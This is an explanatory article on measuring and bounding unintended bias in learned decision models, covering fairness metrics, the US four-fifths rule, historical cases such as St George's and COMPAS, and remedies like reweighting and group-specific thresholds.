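# Setting limits on learned algorithms to reduce unintended bias: methods and how well they hold

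## What bias in a learned model is and what a bound on it does

A learned model is a rule that a computer fits to data and uses to make predictions or other outputs. Banks use learned models to score loan applicants, employers to rank CVs, welfare offices to choose which files to check, and online platforms to decide who sees an advertisement. Such a model can treat groups of people differently even if nobody who built or bought it intended that. Computer scientists, lawyers and regulators have developed ways to keep the difference within a bound, which is a stated numerical limit on how far some measure, such as the share of applicants selected, may differ between groups or from a reference population.

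### From past cases to predictions

A lender might train a model on a table of past borrowers, with one row per person recording inputs such as income and postcode and whether the person repaid. Fitting the model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions come as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. For a new applicant, the model then returns a score, which is in effect an estimate of how often past borrowers with similar inputs repaid. The lender picks a threshold and lends to applicants who score above it.

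No step in this procedure separates the patterns worth using from the ones the lender would rather not act on. If people from one district repaid less often, for whatever reason, low scores for that district make the predictions more accurate, so the fitted model will assign them. By default, an accurate model reproduces the differences between groups in its data.

Leaving race or sex out of the data may not prevent bias, because other inputs often carry the same information. Race and sex are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law or the organisation forbids unequal treatment. A proxy is another input, such as a postcode, that is correlated with a protected attribute. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a system that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers. Cash is more common in everyday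 dealings in some cultures than in others, so the system singles out people from those cultures, even if no one considered culture when designing it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term "redundant encodings" for features that together predict the protected attribute.

*Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026) distinguishes roughly two causes of such differences. The first is that the model may predict less well for one group because of poor data on that group or choices in the design. In 2022 the College, the Dutch human rights institute, found that exam-supervision software could lead to indirect unequal treatment by race if it worked less well for people with dark skin. The second is that the outcome itself may be correlated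 with the protected attribute, in which case a model treats the groups differently because it is accurate. Better data help where the model predicts badly, but where the recorded outcome really does differ between groups, they mostly make the model better at reproducing the difference.

The recorded outcome needs to be checked for bias as carefully as the inputs. Risk scores in criminal courts predict arrests because there is no record of every crime. Similarly, a hiring model may use managers' past ratings in place of a direct measure of how good an employee is. If the police arrested members of one group more readily, or managers rated them unfairly low, the model learns to predict that prejudice along with everything else, and a test against the same records will still show it to be accurate.

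### Three sources of bias

The usual division of the sources of bias is older than most of these systems. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. An error that falls on people at random is not bias in this sense, and neither is a systematic error that costs nobody anything. They then sorted bias by where it comes from:

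- Pre-existing bias is present in society, or in the designers, before the system is. A recruitment model picks it up from an employer's past decisions if women had worse chances in them.
- Technical bias comes from the limits or the construction of the technology. A screen has room for only a few options, so the ones further down the list lose out.
- Emergent bias appears once people use the system, typically some time after the design is finished, for instance when written instructions reach people who cannot read.

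*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) interprets emergent bias in learned models as feedback. In a feedback loop, a model's decisions shape the data that it or its successor later learns from. For example, a lender that turns down every applicant from a district never finds out which of them would have repaid.

The categories overlap in practice. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, considers the division a good start but too coarse, and tests it on Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road during car rides and reported them so that repairs could be allocated. Wealthier neighbourhoods reported more bumps because smartphones were more common there. This could be called pre-existing bias (unequal wealth), technical bias (the app needs a certain kind of phone) or emergent bias (residents were not the users the designers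 expected), and Stinson finds it hard to say which label is right. Stinson prefers to ask at which stage the skew arose (choice of problem, data collection, algorithm design, model building or use) and to treat blame as a separate question.

The location of bias matters because many researchers look for it only in the data. In 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same tool trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. That may well be true of the tool, but Stinson's counterexample involves no training data. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the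 end of the alphabet began two weeks late. The overwhelming majority of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names had no errors to correct. Stinson also describes an exam where alphabetical order put almost only Asian students in one room, but they lost nothing because the room had the same desks and light as the others. The rule did harm in Toronto because teachers were scarce.

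### The confusion matrix and the measures

An analyst measures bias by comparing the model's decisions with actual outcomes. A yes-or-no decision has four possible results, and the table of their counts is called the confusion matrix. Here, "positive" means selected. True positives (TP) are people the model selects who have the predicted outcome, and false positives (FP) are people it selects who do not. False negatives (FN) are people it passes over who have the outcome, and true negatives (TN) are people it passes over who do not. The common measures of fairness between groups come from comparing each group's confusion matrix.

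Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 500 of those in A and 300 of those in B are qualified. The model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, not selected (FN) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified but selected (FP) | 100 | 140 |
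| Unqualified, not selected (TN) | 400 | 560 |
| All selected (TP + FP) | 500 | 380 |

With N for the size of the group, the same counts give these measures:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
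| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63.2% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 36.8% |
| False positive share | FP / N | 10% | 14% |

Statistical parity requires the same selection rate in every group. It fails here because the rates are 12 percentage points apart, with a ratio of 0.76 (38 divided by 50). Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, and it holds exactly here. They also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Precision, the share of those selected who have the predicted outcome, differs widely: four in five of those hired from A were qualified, but fewer than two in three from B. An employer who looked only at the people hired might conclude that the model had favoured B, even though qualified applicants had the same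 chance of being hired in both groups.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false positive share. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) defines the rate as false positives divided by all actual negatives, which for B is 140 out of 700. The share divides false positives by everyone in the group, which for B is 140 out of 1,000. When the rates are equal, B has the larger share because more of its members are unqualified and can therefore be wrongly selected. This difference matters little in hiring, but if selection meant a fraud investigation, a larger share of B's members would be wrongly investigated. The city of Amsterdam chose the false positive share for a welfare model for this kind of reason.

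All of these disagreements come from the unequal base rates. If each group had 500 qualified applicants, the same model would satisfy every criterion at once. Researchers proved in 2016 that an imperfect model cannot do this when base rates differ. A better model would not help with statistical parity either. A perfect one would select 500 people from A and 300 from B, and the selection ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60. Hardt and colleagues call statistical parity demographic parity, and one of their main objections is that it rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. They add that an organisation can satisfy parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. In the example, an employer could reach parity by taking 120 more people from B at random.

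These are good objections if the label "qualified" is accurate. Equalized odds treats each person's recorded outcome as true, so if the record consists of unfair ratings, equal error rates against that record do not protect anyone from the unfairness. Statistical parity does not use recorded outcomes, which is also a practical advantage because a lender does not observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

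Representativeness requires the make-up of an output, such as a list, an audience or a set of images, to match that of a named reference population. Whether a group is over- or under-represented can depend on which population is named. In the example, 43.2% of the 880 people selected come from B, so B is under-represented relative to all applicants, of whom 50% come from B, but over-represented relative to qualified applicants, of whom 37.5% do.

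Measures of bias also conflict in real systems. Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, analysed the city's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The original version flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants and 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, it wrongly flagged 25.86% of the Dutch and 43.88% of the non-Dutch. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants. All three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, was worse for Dutch applicants, at 39.60% against 33.33%. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, and this gap in base rates causes the measures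 to conflict. The gap may not have been real, because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The same measures appear under other names in the research literature. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe the field's terminology and notation as "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, so checking a measure's formula is safer than relying on its name.

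### What a bound does

A bound turns one of these comparisons into a condition. It can limit a difference, for example by requiring selection rates to be within 5 percentage points of each other. It can also limit a ratio, as in the four-fifths rule of US employment practice, under which the lower rate should be at least 0.8 of the higher. The example above fails both. It would pass a ratio bound of 0.75, and it meets any bound on equalized odds, even one of zero. The organisation then looks for the model or decision rule that predicts best among those that satisfy its chosen condition. A tighter bound leaves fewer candidates, and the best of them may predict less well than the model it would otherwise have used.

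A bound of this kind cannot establish why the groups differed. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. Their own measure and statistical parity are both oblivious. They proved that two situations with different causal structures, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens considers that methods which maximise predictive power under a fairness constraint neglect causes, and so are often ineffective in practice and can make discrimination worse. If the problem is that the data contain too little information about one group, for instance, measures during training have only a limited effect.

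An organisation can apply a bound at five places, and which of them are open to it depends largely on what it controls:

- In the data, it can change or reweight the training examples before fitting, so that outcome and group are no longer correlated in them. Reweighting means giving some examples more influence than others.
- In training, it can build the limit into the quantity that fitting minimises. This can give the best predictions for a given bound, but it takes access to the raw data and the training code.
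- At the thresholds, it can leave the model alone and move the cut-off for one group or several. The method of Hardt and colleagues works this way and needs only the score and the group membership of each new applicant, so it suits a model bought from someone else. It also treats people differently by group quite openly, which is a common objection to it.
- In the outputs in use, it can reorder a ranked list or correct the make-up of an audience or a set of images.
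- In the organisation around the model, it can require audits, have people review decisions and settle in advance when to withdraw the system. For the College voor de Rechten van de Mens the last of these is a duty: if nobody finds a remedy for an unjustified over-selection of a protected group, the organisation may not use the algorithm.

### Which measure, which population, and who can enforce it

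Work on these methods has largely addressed three questions: which measure the bound limits, which population it holds for, and who can enforce it.

Choosing a measure starts with identifying the harm. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens points out that an applicant is harmed by not being selected for a job, while a citizen is harmed by being selected for a fraud check. The harmful error is therefore a false negative for the qualified applicant and a false positive for the honest citizen. If the bound limits the wrong error, it can hold while the harm continues. The College advises organisations to describe the disadvantage in plain language before they translate it into a metric.

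Choosing the right population for comparison is difficult. To find out whether a fraud check on small firms disadvantages owners of a certain origin, the institute would compare a firm with others in its sector, not with all small firms in the country. Small datasets and large numbers of categories make the comparison unreliable, and the institute's rule is to leave out any variable it has doubts about. Even a sound comparison describes only the people in the data. Distribution shift, a difference between the people or conditions a model was trained on and those it encounters in use, can cause the model to violate a bound that it satisfied in every test.

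A bound on bias may be voluntary, as it is in the Dutch technical agreement NTA 8047 (Digital Government, *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available*, 2026). The standards institute NEN published the agreement in the summer of 2026 for testing the algorithms that public bodies use to profile citizens. TNO, which helped to write it, describes demographic parity as one of its minimum requirements. If 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly the same proportion should appear among the people the algorithm selects, and an organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or revise its approach. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, by contrast, holds that no generally applicable threshold exists and that each case needs its own assessment. The two positions are compatible as long as a deviation prompts an inquiry and does not decide its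 outcome. The agreement is intended for systems outside the European Union's AI Act, such as hand-written rules for selecting files. The legal ban on discrimination applies whether or not an organisation follows the agreement.

Enforcement also requires records of the protected attributes used in the comparison. Organisations often lack these records, and Dutch law generally requires a legal basis for processing such data. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national statistics office can sometimes work out the proportions for a specific population without revealing who belongs to which group.

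## Before 2012: removing the protected attribute and reweighting the data

US employment law had a numerical test for differences between groups decades before computer scientists built one into a learned model. The test grew out of a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina.

### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

Until July 1965, when the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers only in the station's Labor department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments reserved for whites. The company then dropped the racial rule but required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. From September 1965, existing employees without a diploma could qualify for some of these transfers by passing two tests, including one of general intelligence. The pass marks were so high that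 about half of all high school graduates would have failed.

A district court and an appeals court found no racial purpose behind the diploma and the tests, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) that purpose was irrelevant. An employer may use a requirement that disqualifies Black applicants at a substantially higher rate only if the requirement is related to job performance. Duke Power could not show that its requirements were. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. The Court added that the Act does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. In the terms used here, the diploma was a proxy for race.

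The judgment gave no figure for "substantially higher". In August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, and three other federal agencies supplied one in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the EEOC (2024), the agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. They generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for the disproportionate burden.

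The hiring model in the earlier example fails because its ratio is 0.76. It would have passed with 400 people from B instead of 380.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding when to look closer, and passing or failing it does not settle whether an employer broke the law. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. If ten people from each group applied and the employer selected five from A and three from B, the ratio would be 0.6, but one more hire from B would raise it to 0.8. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance does not plausibly explain a gap of 12 points.

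An employer that fails can still justify its procedure by validating it, usually by showing that scores correlate with job performance. The model in the example would probably pass, because 73% of the people it selected were qualified, compared with 14% of those it rejected. This defence depends on an accurate record of who was qualified. Under the Guidelines, the employer should also look for alternatives and, if two procedures are about equally valid, use the one with the smaller adverse impact. This applies to learned models too, since a developer can often fit several that predict about equally well.

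If an employer's whole selection process has no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine its separate steps, including a model that only screens applicants. They list exceptions, such as a step that prolongs the employer's earlier discrimination.

The rule also has less legal force than its fame suggests. The EEOC (2026) says it can issue binding regulations under this part of the Act only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the agency planned in 2026 to rescind the Guidelines. The ban on disparate impact would remain because it is in the statute.

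### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case of a computer reproducing biased selection comes from St George's, a London medical school. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to take over the first screening of applications, which eliminated about three-quarters of applicants before interview. He wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how the assessors had chosen, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until the results matched. This resembled what a learning algorithm does, except that Franglen did the fitting by hand. By 1979 the program agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

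The application form did not ask about race. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that the program deduced it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. Up to 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or racial origin.

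Some staff noticed the rules on names and birthplaces during an internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school accepted the finding, changed its admissions procedure and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

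Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias to what the selectors were already doing. The 1979 test therefore could not have caught the problem, because a program that treated women and applicants with foreign names fairly would have agreed with the panel less often and looked worse. But the program's bias was easier to prove than the prejudices of human assessors, because investigators could read the deductions in the code.

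The share of minority students at St George's would not have revealed the problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without knowing the make-up of the applicants, which nobody could find out because the application form had no question on racial origin. The Commission therefore recommended adding one. Leaving the question out had not protected anyone from the program, and it had made the harm harder to measure.

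### Why deleting the attribute fails

Removing the protected attribute from the data is the most natural first remedy, but it can go wrong, as a small calculation shows. Take the same 2,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group A and 300 in group B are recorded as qualified. Suppose the employer knows only each applicant's group and postcode. Four-fifths of A live in the north of the city and four-fifths of B in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to be qualified, so postcode adds no information about ability once the group is known.

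| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 400 | 100 |
| A, unqualified | 400 | 100 |
| B, qualified | 60 | 240 |
| B, unqualified | 140 | 560 |
| Share qualified | 46% | 34% |

1. A model that can use the group gives everyone in A a score of 50% and everyone in B a score of 30%. With a threshold of 40%, the employer selects all of A and none of B.
2. The employer deletes the group column and fits the model again. Only the postcode is left, so everyone in the north gets 46% and everyone in the south gets 34%.
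3. With the same threshold, the employer now selects the whole north, which is 800 people from A and 200 from B.

The selection rates are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 0.25. Deletion helps a little, since the ratio was zero before, but the ratio is still far below four-fifths. The model is also less accurate, with 460 qualified people among the 1,000 selected, compared with 500 before. It no longer selects the 200 members of A who live in the south, because of who their neighbours are.

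The employer could also delete the postcode. With these data, every applicant would then get the same score of 40%, so the groups would be treated equally, but the employer would have no basis for choosing among applicants. Real datasets have dozens or thousands of inputs, most of them with some legitimate use. Deleting the few that correlate most closely with the protected attribute leaves many weaker proxies, which can be combined to identify the group more accurately than any one of them could alone. If nine inputs each indicate the right group 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them identifies it 90% of the time.

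Amazon had this problem with a recruiting tool that it began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on ten years of CVs, most of which came from men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral by sex. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

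Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms. But the models covered about 50,000 terms, and the people Dastin spoke to saw no guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in other ways. One source said the technology favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". A list of protected attributes would be unlikely to include those words.

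Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's account gives no selection rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The first data-mining remedies

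Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 2000s under the name "discrimination-aware data mining". In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini of the University of Pisa proposed a way to find discrimination in the if-then rules that software extracts from past decisions. Their test measures how much a rule changes when the protected attribute is added to it. Suppose a bank refused 20% of car loan applicants in one city, but 60% of the foreign workers among them. Adding foreign-worker status to the rule triples the refusal rate, so an analyst who had set the limit at two would flag it. To handle rules that mention only a neighbourhood, they combined the rules with outside knowledge of who lives there.

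Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, brought together methods for reducing discrimination that they had been developing since 2009. All of them change the data before model training. The simplest, suppression, deletes the protected attribute and, in a stronger version, the attributes most closely correlated with it.

A second technique, massaging, changes some of the recorded outcomes. A preliminary model ranks everyone. The analyst then relabels the highest-ranked unqualified members of the disadvantaged group as qualified, and the same number of the lowest-ranked qualified members of the other group as unqualified. In the hiring example, 100 changes in each direction leave 400 people in each group labelled as qualified. Relabelling the people nearest the borderline distorts other patterns in the data least, but it still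 falsifies 200 records, which an employer might find hard to defend if the originals were right.

Reweighting reaches the same balance without altering a record. The aim is that group and outcome should be statistically independent in the weighted data. Two things are independent when the probability of both together equals the product of their separate probabilities, so each combination of group and outcome should carry a total weight of P(group) × P(outcome). Its actual share of the data is P(group and outcome). The weight that turns the actual share into the desired one is therefore

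weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Half of the 2,000 applicants belong to each group, and 40% of all applicants are qualified. Qualified members of A make up 25% of the data, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8.

| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 500 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 400 |
| A, unqualified | 500 | 30% | 25% | 1.20 | 600 |
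| B, qualified | 300 | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, unqualified | 700 | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 600 |

During fitting, the learning algorithm multiplies each error by the person's weight, so a mistake about a qualified member of B counts as 1.33 and one about a qualified member of A counts as 0.8. For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders offer resampling, which duplicates some records and drops others to give the same proportions as weighting. Both methods require the organisation to know the group of everyone in the training data, but not the group of new applicants.

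Reweighting works in the postcode example, where deleting the protected attribute did not. The weighted share of qualified people is 40% in both the north and the south, so the postcode no longer helps the model predict who is qualified. It predicted the outcome only because it revealed the group, and the weights have removed the link between group and outcome.

### What reweighting leaves uncontrolled

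If a professional certificate replaces the postcode, and 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified people in each group hold one, the weights don't change the fitted model. With or without the weights from the table, 73% of certificate holders and 14% of the others are qualified. An employer who selects the certificate holders takes 50% of A and 38% of B. The ratio of these rates is 0.76, so the model fails the four-fifths rule even though the weighted training data are perfectly balanced.

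The weights only remove the association between group and outcome in the training data. An input that predicts the outcome within each group still influences the model's predictions, so selection rates differ if one group has more of it. Many people would call that difference fair if the records of who is qualified are accurate, but the weights don't correct biased records.

Software documentation does not always make this limit clear. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, describes reweighting as ensuring fairness "before classification", which is literally accurate. But according to the documentation of Holistic AI, another toolkit, training on the weighted data "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination". The certificate example contradicts this. Reweighting has no setting for the largest acceptable gap in the model's decisions, so an organisation that uses it, as Amsterdam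 later did for its welfare model, has to measure the gap after fitting.

Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer had already tried changing the model itself in 2010, using naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent of one another once the outcome is known. One of their three methods fits a separate model for each group and adjusts the probabilities until both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate on the training data. This controls the decisions directly, at least for the people in that dataset, but the adjustment is specific to naive Bayes and requires each new applicant's group as an input.

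## 2012 to 2017: adjusting decision thresholds, and the proof that fairness measures conflict

Reweighting and massaging aim for similar selection rates across groups, but an employer could also achieve these by deliberately choosing weak candidates from one group. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave this kind of abuse as a reason not to rely on statistical parity alone. Their alternative, presented at a conference in 2012, compares individuals instead of groups.

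### Treating similar people similarly

Their principle is that two people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. To make this exact, they assume a similarity measure that assigns every pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y), from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose to 1 for people who are entirely different. The decision rule gives each person a probability of selection, and for a yes-or-no decision it must satisfy

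|P(x selected) − P(y selected)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 55% and 65%. The decision rule must assign probabilities because a fixed cut-off can accept one person and reject another who is almost identical. Many rules satisfy the condition, including one that gives everyone the same chance. An organisation can use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to find the rule that best suits its aims.

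Dwork and colleagues said that one of the most challenging aspects of their framework was justifying the assumption that a measure like d is available. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They pointed out that lenders already use credit scores this way, and colleges use combinations of grades and test scores. However, people who disagree about discrimination often disagree about these measures, for instance whether a good score from a poor school is equivalent to a better score from a rich one. Dwork and colleagues also proved that their condition guarantees similar selection rates for two groups only if the measure places the groups close together, so the choice of measure largely determines how differently the groups may fare.

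*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reduces the work by having a panel of experts compare only a small sample of pairs. No sample can ensure that the condition holds for every pair, so the method provides a weaker guarantee. Most decisions still have no agreed measure to sample from.

### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues returned to comparing groups. They used recorded outcomes instead of a similarity measure, because organisations usually have those records. Their method adjusts a trained model so that it satisfies equalized odds or equal opportunity.

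The simplest case is a model that only answers yes or no. The organisation can keep each answer or reverse it at random, with probabilities that depend on the answer and the person's group. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one, the error rates it can reach for a group fill a four-sided region. The corners are:

- (0, 0), where it rejects everyone;
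- (1, 1), where it accepts everyone;
- (FPR, TPR), where it keeps every answer;
- (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR), where it reverses every answer.

Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so the organisation looks for the best pair of rates that can be achieved for every group. With two groups, this is a linear programme with four unknowns.

The same kind of random change can repair the earlier hiring example, which failed the four-fifths rule. The employer selects 20 more people at random from B's 620 rejected applicants, and about two of those 20 are qualified.

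| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 380 | 400 |
| Ratio to A's selection rate | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80.6% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 22.6% |
| Precision | 63.2% | 60.5% |

B now passes, but equalized odds no longer holds exactly, because A is still at 20% and 80%. If the employer had a score for each applicant, it could take the 20 highest-scoring applicants it had rejected and would probably lose less precision.

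A score also allows a separate threshold for each group. Suppose another model sorts the same 2,000 applicants into four bands and predicts less well for group B.

| Band | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| Good | 125 | 50 | 120 | 140 |
| Fair | 75 | 150 | 45 | 210 |
| Weak | 0 | 250 | 15 | 280 |

If the employer selects everyone in the top two bands, the true positive rate is 85% in A and 80% in B, and the false positive rate is 20% in A and 30% in B. Each threshold gives each group a pair of rates that can be plotted as a point, and the line through a group's points is its ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The employer can reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds' points by choosing at random between those thresholds. The useful points within reach are therefore those between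 the curve and the diagonal, the line on which decisions are no better than a lottery.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the employer could raise B's true positive rate to 85% by also taking a random third of B's fair band, which adds 15 qualified and 70 unqualified people. With a finely graded score, it could lower B's threshold instead of choosing at random.

Equalized odds is harder because no threshold for A gives the same two error rates as a threshold for B, apart from selecting everyone or no one. The employer can leave B at 30% and 80% and move A there:

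1. It selects everyone in A's strong band, which gives a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%.
2. It tosses a coin for each person in A's good and fair bands. These contain 40% of A's qualified and 40% of its unqualified applicants, so each rate rises by 20 points.
3. A is now at 80% and 30%, the same as B.

The employer hires 25 fewer qualified and 50 more unqualified people from A, and nobody in B gains. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while helping no one is called levelling down. The method generally carries this risk, because equalized odds can never do better than the score does for the group that the score predicts worst.

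Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in this because poor predictions for a group now cost the organisation money, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group. They advised organisations to improve their inputs and data first, and to adjust thresholds only when they can't. They also proved that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that satisfy the criterion.

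They estimated the cost using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed a lender that profits from lending to borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people when the threshold was the same for everyone. Under statistical parity, they were more likely to qualify. The profit figures are only illustrative, because "default" meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

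### The COMPAS dispute

Unequal error rates had become a public controversy in May 2016, a few months before this method appeared. The newsroom ProPublica had investigated COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrests. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A positive is someone labeled higher risk, so a false positive harms the defendant.

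| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low risk, rearrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, not rearrested (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe answered that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the precision figures show. It considered the gap in error rates a natural result of applying unbiased scoring to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica agreed that this explained part of the gap, but argued that the system looked very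 different to defendants it had wrongly classed as future criminals.

The gap in false positive rates matters if the risk label affects punishment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered a policy that adds the same extra time to the sentence of everyone labelled higher-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the extra time multiplied by that gap. If the extra time were ten months, Black defendants in Broward County who were not rearrested would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

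According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building ProPublica's dataset raised the overall share of people rearrested within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Both sides also relied on arrest records, which may be biased and are far from complete. US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the 2015 statistics that Chouldechova cites.

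### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the same table because base rate, precision and error rates are tied together. Chouldechova expressed the link in one equation, which follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The true positives are TP = TPR × p × N.
2. The false positives are FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N.
3. Among the people selected, FP / TP = (1 − precision) / precision.
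4. Putting the first two lines into the third and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is perfect or the model finds no true positives. In Broward County, p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate, was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal precision and true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, so the base rates made some gap unavoidable but did not determine its size.

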